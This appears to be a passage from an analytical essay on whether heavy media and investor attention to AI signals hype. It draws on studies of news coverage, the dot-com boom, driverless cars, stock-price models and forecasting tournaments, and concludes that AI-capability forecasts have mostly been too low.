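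The study shows how people promoted chatbots, but it can't show that they promised too much. Bareis interprets a sample he chose himself, and he defines hype from the start as exaggerated and implausible. One of his examples is Bill Gates's claim in 2023 that AI was as revolutionary as mobile phones and the internet. That forecast looks reasonable as of late 2026.

A more systematic study, *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), found surprisingly little hype. Three trained coders classified 208 articles about AI published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Most of the articles contained neither grandiose claims about AI's future nor complaints that AI had failed to meet earlier expectations, but the complaints were more common than the grandiose claims. Just over half of the articles mentioned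 AI's shortcomings. The grandiose claims usually took up a sentence or two and came from people in the industry.

Vicsek and colleagues also recorded whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion. They counted university researchers who were developing the product as having a stake.

| People quoted | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake | 52 | 71% | 21% |
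| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The differences are large, but they don't prove that the sources determined the tone. A reporter will naturally call the company that makes a useful new product when writing about it, but may not call a developer when writing about police surveillance. The newspaper mattered too: 58% of articles in the business-minded *Journal* mostly described benefits, compared with 29% in the *Post*. Still, readers can easily check whom an article quotes, and should be more cautious about an enthusiastic one that quotes only the developers.

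All these articles appeared before ChatGPT. Coverage in the three papers peaked in 2019, declined, and then surged in 2023. Vicsek and colleagues note that this does not fit a curve with a single dramatic peak. It also makes it harder to treat disappointment as a return to realism, because the *Journal* reported researchers calling for lower expectations in 2022, only months before ChatGPT's release.

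### Adding ".com" to a name

The dot-com boom provides an unusually clean example of enthusiasm for a technology affecting share prices. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001) studied 95 companies that changed their names to internet-style ones, mostly by adding ".com", between June 1998 and July 1999. The companies' shares earned an average abnormal return of about 74% over the ten days around the announcement.

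A company that changes its name may also be changing its strategy, and in 1998 a move onto the internet could have been good news. To account for this, the researchers sorted the companies by how much of their business involved the internet. The gains were similar across the groups, including companies whose main business had nothing to do with the internet. Investors were apparently responding to the association with the internet rather than to information about what the companies did.

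Cooper and his co-authors found no sign that the shares fell back in the months after the announcements, which made the gains look like a response to real information. But the name changes all took place before the crash, when enthusiasm was still lifting the whole sector. The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, peaked at 5,049 in March 2000, lost 78% by October 2002, and did not regain its peak until 2015.

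After the crash, companies began removing ".com" from their names. In a 2005 follow-up, Cooper, Rau and three other researchers found that this also raised share prices, by about 64% over the 60 days around the announcement. It is difficult to explain both results by what the companies were actually worth.

Bad forecasts contributed to the boom too. A claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days spread from the telecommunications industry to the press, and the US Commerce Department repeated it in a 1998 report. At that rate, traffic would grow more than twelvefold in a year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, estimated in 1998 that traffic was roughly doubling each year. It had grown at something like the faster rate for a short time in 1995 and 1996, and people kept repeating the claim after it had stopped being true. Telephone companies laid far more cable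 than they could use for years.

The enthusiasts were still right that people would shop online. Online sales rose from about 1% of US retail sales in 2000 to about 16% in 2024, according to the US Census Bureau.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a better test of predicted timing, because their developers made specific predictions. In March 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said his team was committed to making sure that his 11-year-old son, who would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, would not need one. That December Elon Musk told *Fortune* that Tesla would achieve complete autonomy in about two years. In August 2016 Ford promised to have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in commercial service by 2021. A month later John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of its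 rides within five years.

Self-driving cars did not arrive on schedule. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The following year Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, admitted that the industry had overestimated how soon the cars would arrive. Uber and Lyft sold their self-driving divisions in 2020 and 2021. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis at the end of 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

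Google's project continued as Waymo, which opened a service without human drivers to the public near Phoenix in 2020 and was providing 100,000 paid rides a week by August 2024. In November 2026 *Fortune* reported more than half a million a week, even though Waymo had paused freeway rides after California barred its cars from the state's freeways. The company's estimated value roughly followed Gartner's curve. Morgan Stanley's analysts valued it at $175 billion in 2018, and investors valued it at about $30 billion in 2020 and $126 billion in February 2026.

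Zimmer's prediction is still far from coming true for the industry as a whole. Uber arranged 3.5 billion trips in the third quarter of 2025, or about 270 million a week, which is more than 500 times Waymo's total. The most confident forecasts of 2015 and 2016 were therefore wrong by at least five to ten years. But anyone who concluded in 2022 that driverless taxis would never work was also wrong, and was proved wrong much sooner.

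Most of the companies that had paid for the boom gained little from the recovery. Even if a technology does recover from its trough, advice to keep shares in a particular developer may be terrible.

### How many technologies complete the cycle

The internet and driverless cars are memorable partly because they recovered after a slump. People who say that every great technology passes through a trough usually have successes such as railways or the web in mind. They are less likely to think of technologies that collapsed and disappeared, or of those that spread steadily without much drama. A fair test of the hype cycle requires choosing a set of technologies before their outcomes are known, then following all of them.

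*Scrutinizing Gartner's Hype Cycle Approach* (Steinert and Leifer, 2010) and *The Hype Cycle Model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) both compared Gartner's hype cycle model with its successive reports and found that where Gartner placed technologies on the cycle often didn't fit the model. The 2016 paper concludes that researchers should keep studying peaks and disappointments in expectations, though not necessarily with Gartner's model.

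For *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the venture capitalist Michael Mullany went through Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies from 2000 onwards and counted more than 200 technologies, over 50 of which appeared in only one year. He thought only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, had entered the curve early and then moved along it even somewhat predictably. Many of the technologies that became important in those years never appeared in the early part of the curve.

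A technology that disappears from Gartner's chart has not necessarily failed. Gartner may rename it, merge it with another or decide that it is no longer new. For example, Gartner left AI cloud services off its 2025 chart because they had become ordinary, according to BigDATAwire. Mullany's count is therefore better evidence that the charts are hard to use for forecasting than that most technologies fail.

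*Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (*The Economist*, 2024) estimates that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through a trough of despondency to widespread use. Six in ten of those that enter the trough never recover. Together, these figures imply that about half of breakthrough technologies enter the trough, since the fifth that recover make up four in ten of those that enter (0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5). About three in ten enter and never recover. The other half either succeed or fade away without entering the trough.

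On these numbers, sharp disappointment is common, and a technology in the trough would have about a 40% chance of recovering. This base rate is a sensible starting point when little else is known about a technology. It would have been a poor estimate for generative AI in 2025, which already had hundreds of millions of users.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us about the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that a panel judged fewer than half of them to have come about in time, so Kahn and Wiener were overconfident. But the panel judged about 80% of the predictions in computing and communications correct, far more than in any other field. Forecasts may overshoot less in computing than the famous failures suggest, although one list can't settle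 this.

### Wrong about the date or wrong about the importance

Roy Amara, who ran the Institute for the Future in California, is known for remarking that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The dot-com investors fit this description, as do the people who expected driverless taxis by 2020. But Dean Kamen, who invented the Segway, a self-balancing electric scooter, overestimated long-run demand for it too. He expected to be selling 10,000 a week by the end of 2002. At that rate, Segway would have sold in 14 weeks the roughly 140,000 it actually sold before ending production in 2020.

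A mistake about timing alone can justify a large fall in prices. Say a business will be worth $100 billion once its technology works, and investors want a return of 10% a year. If they expect to wait two years, the business is worth about $83 billion now. If they learn that the wait will be ten years, it is worth about $39 billion. The price should drop by more than half, even though investors still think the technology will be just as important. A crash in AI shares would therefore be weak evidence that AI will turn out to be unimportant.

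During a trough, the two kinds of error are difficult to tell apart. Driverless cars in 2020 and the Segway in 2003 had both missed their targets badly. The most useful sign is whether use of the technology keeps growing after the excitement fades. American online retail sales grew from about $28 billion in 2000 to about $45 billion in 2002, while the Nasdaq collapsed. By this standard, generative AI in 2025 looked much more like online shopping than the Segway, since its abilities and sales both kept growing after Gartner placed it in the trough.

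## The case that attention follows real information

Generative AI was constantly in the news in 2025, partly because hundreds of millions of people were using it. Editors look for stories that matter to their readers, and investors look up companies whose prospects have changed. If attention mostly follows importance, a forecaster who discounts every heavily covered development loses information.

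Suppose that 10 of a year's 100 AI announcements turn out to matter, and that the press heavily covers 8 of those 10 and 18 of the other 90. A heavily covered announcement then has an 8 in 26 chance of mattering, or 31%, compared with 2 in 74, or about 3%, for the rest. Giving both groups the same weight would therefore be a serious mistake, even though most of the heavily covered announcements don't matter and examples of empty hype are easy to find. Coverage is less informative to someone who has read the technical report, because she already has most of the information the editors used.

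The share prices of companies with new technologies often soar and then collapse. People who think attention follows real information argue that this can happen even if investors make no mistakes.

### Why uncertainty can make a share more valuable

A standard formula for the value of a share, the Gordon growth model, is

price / next year's dividend = 1 / (r − g)

Here r is the yearly return investors require and g is the dividend's yearly growth rate. If investors require 10% and know the dividend will grow by 5% a year, the share is worth 1 / (0.10 − 0.05) = 20 times next year's dividend.

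Now suppose that growth is equally likely to be 2% or 8%. The share would be worth 12.5 times the dividend in the bad case and 50 times in the good case, an average of 31.25. Expected growth is still 5%, but uncertainty has raised the price by 56%, because fast growth adds more to the value than slow growth takes away. If investors then learn that growth will be only 2%, the price falls by 60%. This fall would look like a burst bubble, although the price was right both before and after the news.

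*Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (Pastor and Veronesi, 2004) uses this reasoning to argue that technology shares may not have been overpriced at their peak. In its example, a share costs 50 times its dividend and investors require a return of 20%. If investors know the dividend's growth rate, it must be 18% to justify the price. If they are unsure, and think any rate within about seven percentage points of the average is equally likely, an average of 13.06% is enough.

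This example depends heavily on the highest growth rates. Possible rates extend to just under 20%, where the formula gives an infinite price, and about 62% of the share's value comes from a 7% chance that growth will exceed 19%. Pastor and Veronesi's full model is more realistic, because competition eventually removes a company's unusual profits. They used it to calculate how much uncertainty would justify Nasdaq prices on 10 March 2000, and found the amount high but plausible, since it implied price swings about as large as the real ones. But speculation can also cause large swings, so this check doesn't rule out a bubble. They accept that some investors behaved irrationally, and cite the study of companies that added ".com" to their names.

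### A boom and bust without a mistake

Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, extend the argument to technologies that change the whole economy. Their model works like this:

1. A new technology appears, and it is as likely to lower the economy's productivity as to raise it.
2. Switching the whole economy to it at once would be too risky, so people try it in a few small companies and learn from the results.
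3. While these companies are tiny, their failure would barely affect anyone's total wealth. Investors demand no extra return for the risk, so uncertainty raises the share price, as in the example above.
4. Good results raise the companies' expected profits and push their shares up. They also make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology.
5. Once wide adoption is likely, a disappointment would hurt everyone at once. Investors can no longer avoid the risk by spreading their money around, so they demand a higher return, and prices fall.

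The economy adopts the technology if its expected productivity gain is at least

−log(1 − κ) / A + ½(γ − 1)Aσ²

Switching costs a share κ of the economy's capital. People's risk aversion is γ, the remaining uncertainty about the gain is σ², and A is larger when more time remains to use the technology. Higher costs, more uncertainty and greater risk aversion all raise the expected gain needed to justify switching.

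Prices can fall while the news is still good. Suppose that investors require a return of 8% from a share whose dividend is growing at 5%. Under the Gordon formula, the share is worth 33 times next year's dividend. Good results then raise expected growth to 6%, but they also make wide adoption likely, and investors start to require 11%. The share is now worth 20 times next year's dividend, a drop of 40%.

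Investors in Pástor and Veronesi's model can't predict the fall in share prices. In 50,000 simulations, the economy adopted the technology only about 2% of the time. In those cases, the new companies' shares typically rose and then fell relative to the book value of their assets. On average across all the simulations, investors earned the returns they had expected. The boom and bust appear only when someone looks back and picks out the technologies that succeeded, as historians of technology usually do.

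Pástor and Veronesi find some support for their model in beta, which measures how far a group of shares tends to move when the rest of the market moves by 1%. The Nasdaq's beta doubled from 1.0 to 2.0 between 1997 and the middle of 2002, as the model predicts for a technology whose risk is spreading through the economy. The beta of American railway shares rose from about 0.2 in 1850 to 1.8 in 1856. Railway shares fell by 58% between June 1853 and October 1857, while other shares fell by 34%. The railway figures depend on a few companies, and the low point came during a banking panic, although the decline had begun well before. Pástor and Veronesi also admit that their model can't explain the overbuilding of internet cable in the 1990s and that irrational behaviour may have contributed to the boom.

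*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, by Gutierrez and Ready (2026), makes a more damaging criticism. In the simplest version of the model, the economy has a single chance to adopt the technology, on a fixed date. Just before that date, a small piece of good news can change the outlook from "never" to "now", so the return that investors require jumps. If people can adopt the technology whenever they like, each piece of good news only brings the expected date a little closer. The risk then builds up gradually, and share prices keep rising. Pástor and Veronesi had also tried flexible timing and reported very similar results, but they showed the ratio of price to book value. That ratio falls because book value grows faster than the share price, which can still be rising.

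The dot-com crash does not fit the model well either. Under the model, prices should have fallen while profits were still improving, but Gutierrez and Ready find that the profitability of highly valued Nasdaq companies fell along with their share prices.

This weakens the model more than it weakens the broader view. Falling profits are real information, and investors who sold because of them acted sensibly. The simpler argument about uncertainty also holds, since it does not depend on when the economy adopts the technology. Neither point shows that prices were right at the peak.

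### What happens after an industry doubles

The economist Eugene Fama doubts that bubbles exist in any useful sense. Around the time of his Nobel lecture, *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing* (2013), he defined a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". He argues that shares do not, on average, earn unusually low returns after rising sharply.

Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) tested this in *Bubbles for Fama*, using American industries from 1928 to 2012. They defined a run-up as a gain of at least 100% in an industry's shares over two years that also beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. They also required a gain over five years, to exclude recoveries from earlier falls. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% from any point in the following two years.

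Greenwood and colleagues found 40 run-ups, of which 21 ended in a crash. An ordinary industry had only a 14% chance of crashing in any two-year period. But although the industries that crashed returned an average of −42% over the two years after the run-up was identified, the other 19 returned an average of +46%. The average return across all 40 was therefore about zero, the same as the market's.

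The table shows what happened after run-ups of different sizes. The last column is the industry's average return minus the market's.

| Minimum rise in two years | Run-ups | Crashed within two years | Next two years, relative to market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | +3% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | +1% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 0% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | −14% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | −10% |

Fama is therefore mostly right about average returns, though less clearly so after the largest rises because there are few cases. He is wrong if he means that a sharp rise gives no warning of a crash. Someone who bought an industry after it had doubled took a large risk of a crash and, on average, earned nothing extra for it. Safe government debt would have returned about 10 percentage points more over the two years, although the difference is not statistically significant.

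Betting on a crash would have been difficult too. In the industries that crashed, prices rose another 30% on average before they peaked. Computer hardware shares met the definition of a run-up in March 1999 and then gained another 113% over 17 months. Healthcare shares met it in April 1978 and rose another 70% over the next two years without crashing. Results outside the United States were similar. Of 107 run-ups, 53 ended in a crash, and the average return over the next two years matched the local market's.

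The run-ups that crashed differed from the others in several ways. Their share prices had become more volatile, and more of the rise had come in the second year. Newer companies had risen more than older ones, and the stock market as a whole was more expensive. In industries that later crashed, 34% of companies had issued new shares in the past year, compared with 22% in the others.

Trading volume did not help predict which run-ups would end in a crash, because it was high in nearly all of them. Barber and Odean used heavy trading as one of their measures of attention. The finding suggests that investors crowd into industries with real prospects as readily as into those without, so heavy trading is a poor guide to whether prices are too high.

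These 40 cases provide less evidence than 40 independent ones would, because four are parts of the dot-com boom and another four are industries that soared just before the crash of 1929. Greenwood and colleagues also tested eleven features, so one or two might have seemed useful by chance. They adjusted for this and still found that some features predicted returns, and most of the same features predicted crashes abroad. Even so, a crash does not prove that the earlier price was wrong, since investors may have been reasonable both in hoping for success and in selling when they were disappointed.

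### Whose attention it is

Professional investors have more time and better data than amateurs, so their attention should follow real information more closely. In *Market Returns and a Tale of Two Types of Attention*, Da, Hua and colleagues (2023) compared the two groups across the whole American stock market. They measured amateurs' attention by Google searches for companies' ticker symbols from 2004 to 2019, and professionals' attention by reading and searching on Bloomberg terminals, an expensive data service, from 2010 to 2019. Both measures give large companies more weight.

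After a typical-sized rise in amateur investors' attention, the market returned 0.23 percentage points less over the following week than it otherwise would have. The reduction was about 0.33 points when shares were hard to trade and 0.76 points when betting against them was expensive, but close to zero when trading was easy, as one would expect if amateurs briefly push prices too high. The effect can reach the whole market, although it lasts only days.

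In general, professionals' attention had no clear relation to later returns. But before major scheduled news, such as employment figures, central bank meetings or the busiest days for company results, a typical-sized rise in attention preceded a market gain of about 0.19 points over the following week. Da and colleagues suggest that professionals read more when a lot is at stake, and that the gain is a reward for holding shares through the uncertainty. On this explanation, professionals' attention doesn't itself make prices rise.

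The evidence of cause and effect is better for amateurs than for professionals. People search less for shares on days when unrelated sensational news distracts them. Da and colleagues used only the changes in searching caused by these distractions and found that more attention still led to lower returns. They couldn't run the same test for professionals, whose reading barely changed on such days.

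Professional reading also tends to surge before amateur searches rise, while the reverse pattern is weak. Professionals may have been studying a company for days before the public looks it up. Specialists' attention is therefore probably a better sign of a piece of AI news's importance than the number of people sharing it.

Attention from amateur investors may sometimes help prices reflect real information. Storms, Kapraun and Rudolf (2015), in *Can Retail Investor Attention enhance Market Efficiency?*, studied how closely European and American shares followed their national markets. In rising markets, shares moved more independently in weeks when people searched for them more, which the researchers take as a sign that prices reflected news about the individual companies. In falling markets, shares moved less independently in such weeks, perhaps because amateurs were selling whatever others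 were selling. The measure is debatable, since a share can also move independently because of a rumour.

### When too few people are looking

Studies of company results suggest that share prices are less accurate when investors pay less attention, which is the opposite of what we would expect if attention only distorted prices. In 2009 the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Joshua Pollet compared results announced on Fridays, when investors may be thinking about the weekend, with those announced on other days. As Storms and colleagues report, share prices responded less to the Friday announcements at first, and then drifted further in the direction of the news.

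Suppose a company's results justify a 10% rise in its share price. If the results are announced on a normal day, the price might rise 8% at once and 2% over the following weeks. If they are announced on a Friday, it might rise only 6% at once, leaving 4% for later. Anyone selling on Friday evening would get too little for her shares, even though the information was public.

Companies choose when to announce their results, so those that report on Fridays may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their share prices. Another 2009 study, by David Hirshleifer and colleagues, found a similar delay when many companies reported on the same day and competed for investors' attention. This comparison partly avoids the problem, because a company has little control over how many others report that day.

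More attention also seems to reduce the delay. Storms and colleagues cite research in which prices jumped less on the day of an announcement when people had searched heavily beforehand, probably because investors had already worked out part of the news. In another study they cite, the later drift was weaker when people had searched more.

Discounting famous developments is therefore at most half of the correction an AI forecaster needs. Almost everyone may give too little weight to an important result that comes out in the same week as a major model release. A forecaster who reacts less to the release but never looks for the neglected result may end up less accurate than before.

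### Price moves without new information

The view that attention follows information is weakest when there was no new information, as with the front-page article about EntreMed or the list in Robinhood's app. Uncertainty can justify a high price, and bad news can justify a fall, but neither can explain why prices regularly fall back after a burst of attention from amateur investors. Investors who used information well would have anticipated this pattern, and their trading would have eliminated it.

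Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that these effects are limited. A loss of 0.23 percentage points in a week is tiny compared with the doubling of an industry, and the largest reversals occur in small companies whose shares are hard to bet against. The evidence fits the claim that attention usually follows information but also adds a temporary push to prices much better than it fits the claim that prices are always right.

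Even this version is more convincing for share prices than for forecasts of AI capabilities. A professional who notices that a large company is overpriced can often profit within weeks by betting against it, and her trades help correct the price. Someone who thinks the public expects AGI ten years too early or too late has no comparable way to profit from the mistake, so it can last much longer.

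## The case that AI has been underestimated despite the coverage

Discounting AI news because it gets heavy coverage improves a forecast only if the forecast would otherwise have been too high. It's too early to tell whether forecasts of AGI are too high, but forecasters in surveys and tournaments have also made many predictions about what AI would be able to do within one to three years, and those can now be checked. The predictions that were badly wrong mostly underestimated AI's capabilities.

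### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, people whose forecasts in earlier tournaments had been unusually accurate. Others were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants made predictions and tried to persuade each other to change them. Of the 172 questions, 38 had answers by mid-2025.

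Four of the results concerned what AI could do. MATH is a benchmark of competition problems for school students, MMLU asks multiple-choice questions in dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school students, and AI systems first reached its gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows how likely each group had thought these results were, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

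| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| The score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, superforecasters gave these results a 9.7% chance and domain experts gave them 24.6%. The experts' forecasts would have been less accurate if a sceptic had lowered them on the assumption that people exaggerate the prospects of a technology they work on.

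Participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast had been $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Adjusting every forecast to assume slower technological progress would have improved those for hydrogen and carbon capture but made those for AI worse.

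Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that assumes the current trend will continue. The rule did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that never happened. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but still not clearly better than the rule.

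Forecasters had made similar errors before the tournament. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted benchmark scores for the following year. They expected the best MMLU score to be 57.1%, but it was 67.5%. On MATH they expected about 13%, but the best model scored about 50%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, reports that forecasts were too low again in Steinhardt's next contest, and that AI experts' forecasts had been even lower.

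Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly Longitudinal Expert AI Panel have since made the same kind of mistake. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that their median forecast for the best 2026 score on a hard coding benchmark was 14%, and that a model reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

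Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to predict where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI helped analyse the answers. The 421 respondents were far from typical. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that these machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

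The table compares the median forecasts with the results. The "discounted" forecasts reduce every predicted rise by a quarter, as a reader might have done if they assumed that the respondents had fallen for hype.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Discounted forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning problems (human expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.98 | 1.13 |
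| SWE-Bench Verified: real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 55% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 51% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 30.5% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $13 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 1.6% | 0.625% |

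The discount makes five of the seven forecasts worse and improves only those for SWE-Bench Verified and public concern. Some starting values rose while the survey was open because OpenAI announced o3, a much better model. Using the later values does not change which forecasts improve.

The respondents predicted scores on RE-Bench and FrontierMath well. Epoch AI also called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but it based that on a result of 66.3%, since corrected to 72.6%, which makes the forecast almost 13 points too low. The largest benchmark error was on Cybench. Some respondents had stressed how hard its tasks were without looking at the trend in scores, and many thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish evidence that their models could hack.

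Revenue was the biggest surprise. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure based on OpenAI's sales in August 2024. By December the three companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue only to double or triple, and from there it grew about 4.8-fold. Respondents were overconfident about revenue too. Only 58% of the ranges they gave with 80% confidence contained the true figure, compared with 87% for RE-Bench.

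Respondents also underestimated one measure of danger. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", which it did. But they expected the public to worry about AI much more than it did. People who follow AI closely may overestimate how much attention others pay to it.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, finished third in the survey. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she was too optimistic about nearly every benchmark and far too pessimistic about revenue, which she expected to reach about $17 billion. Raising or lowering all her forecasts would not have corrected both errors, even though they came from one person in one year.

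### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest ran the survey again for 2026, with a closing date of 25 January, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Most of the answers depend on the situation on 31 December, so nobody can score it fully yet. Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, has markets on several of the same questions, and these give an early indication of the answers.

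The best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier was 18.8% in December 2025, according to Manifold. In February 2026, traders in Manifold's market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31, 2026?* considered 60% to 70% the most likely range, and prices implied about a 13% chance of 80% or more.

So far the traders look about right on two broader measures. In March, traders in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* thought the most likely range was 170 to 175, and the index reached 174 in November. In Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, traders thought the most likely doubling times were four and a half months or less. METR's estimate in November was about 3.6 months.

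Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show how hard it can be to tell whether someone has underestimated AI. In January she predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. Within weeks METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached about 12 hours, though the data were consistent with anything from 5 to 66 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. In November METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. These tasks differ from the ones she had in mind, but on this evidence her first forecast was close and her revised one was too high.

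She also listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. She checked them in mid-August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably made a passable visual novel, a simple story game with choices for the player. She judged that AI had also met, in spirit, her prediction about a publishable mathematics paper, since AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions. But it was nowhere near organizing a wedding for 100 guests.

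Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but her list only modestly supports this. Her original probabilities implied that AI would manage about five of the ten tasks by the end of December, or roughly three by mid-August if progress was steady. She counted three or four. The surprise was mostly in mathematics, while logistics and video were about on schedule.

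Revenue again grew quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $105 billion a year by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). Cotra had predicted $110 billion for December, a figure that also included xAI.

### Forecasts that were too high or about right

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, ran an AI Progress Tournament with questions commissioned in 2019 by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked where each of those results fell within the range Metaculus had predicted. If forecasts are unbiased, results should land in the upper half of the range about as often as in the lower half.

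Across all the questions, Metaculus forecasters overestimated progress. But they underestimated progress on benchmarks, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their forecasts were also slightly too high for economic measures such as technology companies' share values, though this could easily have been chance. Prieto doubts that all of these measures are informative about AI. Some of the computing questions concerned the world's top 500 supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a given half-year may depend on conference deadlines.

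An older survey offers a direct test of whether a general discount would have helped. In 2016 AI Impacts, a research group, asked machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 things, such as writing good Python code or folding laundry. Levermore (2023) estimated that the researchers had expected about nine of these by February 2023, and judged that ten had happened. He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

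The researchers' forecasts scored 0.21 in Levermore's analysis, where lower is better. If they had discounted for hype by expecting every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, their score would have worsened to about 0.27, and if they had expected everything sooner by the same factor, it would have worsened to 0.29. Text and coding moved faster than they expected, while robotics and game playing moved more slowly. Levermore had to use his own judgment about which milestones AI had met, but his result is a reason not to shift every forecast in the same direction.

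Predictions that individuals choose to publish have a worse record. In *2025 in AI predictions* and earlier annual posts, jessicata collects such predictions and checks old ones. Those about 2025 mostly overestimated AI. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year. Another person predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult benchmark, but the best score was around 37%. jessicata points out that people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely than others to expect impressive AI.

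This probably explains much of the apparent conflict. Someone who expects ordinary progress has little reason to announce it, and few people would share the announcement. In a survey, everyone answers the same question, including people with unexciting answers. A bold prediction from a famous executive therefore warrants more skepticism than the median of several hundred forecasts.

### How much the errors prove

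Survey organizers tend to choose benchmarks that researchers are working on but AI can't yet do well. The best score on a fixed benchmark also can't fall. Cotra admits that she picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI. A survey about planning weddings, doing laundry and keeping a small business's accounts might have found that people expected too much of AI.

However, the choice of questions does not fully explain the errors. Forecasters knew which benchmarks they were being asked about and could have predicted fast progress on them. The choice would have made their forecasts too low only if the organizers had picked benchmarks that improved faster than the forecasters expected. That is possible, but much harder to do by accident than picking benchmarks that improve quickly.

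A more serious problem is that a high benchmark score may have little practical value. Companies train models to do well on popular benchmarks, and the tasks are tidier than real work. RE-Bench, for example, gives quick feedback and rarely requires handling several jobs at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. The revenue figures are the best evidence against this objection, because customers paid far more for AI than forecasters expected. Epoch AI suggests that AI may matter even more than people thought, despite the hype. But the evidence is mostly about a few fast-growing companies, and revenue is a weak guide to whether AI can do whole jobs.

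These results also provide fewer independent tests than they appear to. A forecaster who is as likely to be too low as too high has a 1 in 16 chance of being too low on four unrelated questions. But the same advances in language models helped with MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad. If one surprise caused all four errors, the chance is closer to 1 in 2, and the four results provide little more evidence than one. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, likewise warn that too few AGI forecasts have resolved to show whose probabilities are reliable.

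The AI Digest respondents' benchmark forecasts were mostly good, but their views were unusual, and a more typical group would probably have given lower forecasts and done worse. Their success also does not show that they are right about AGI, since those who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 were no more accurate about benchmarks than those who expected it later.

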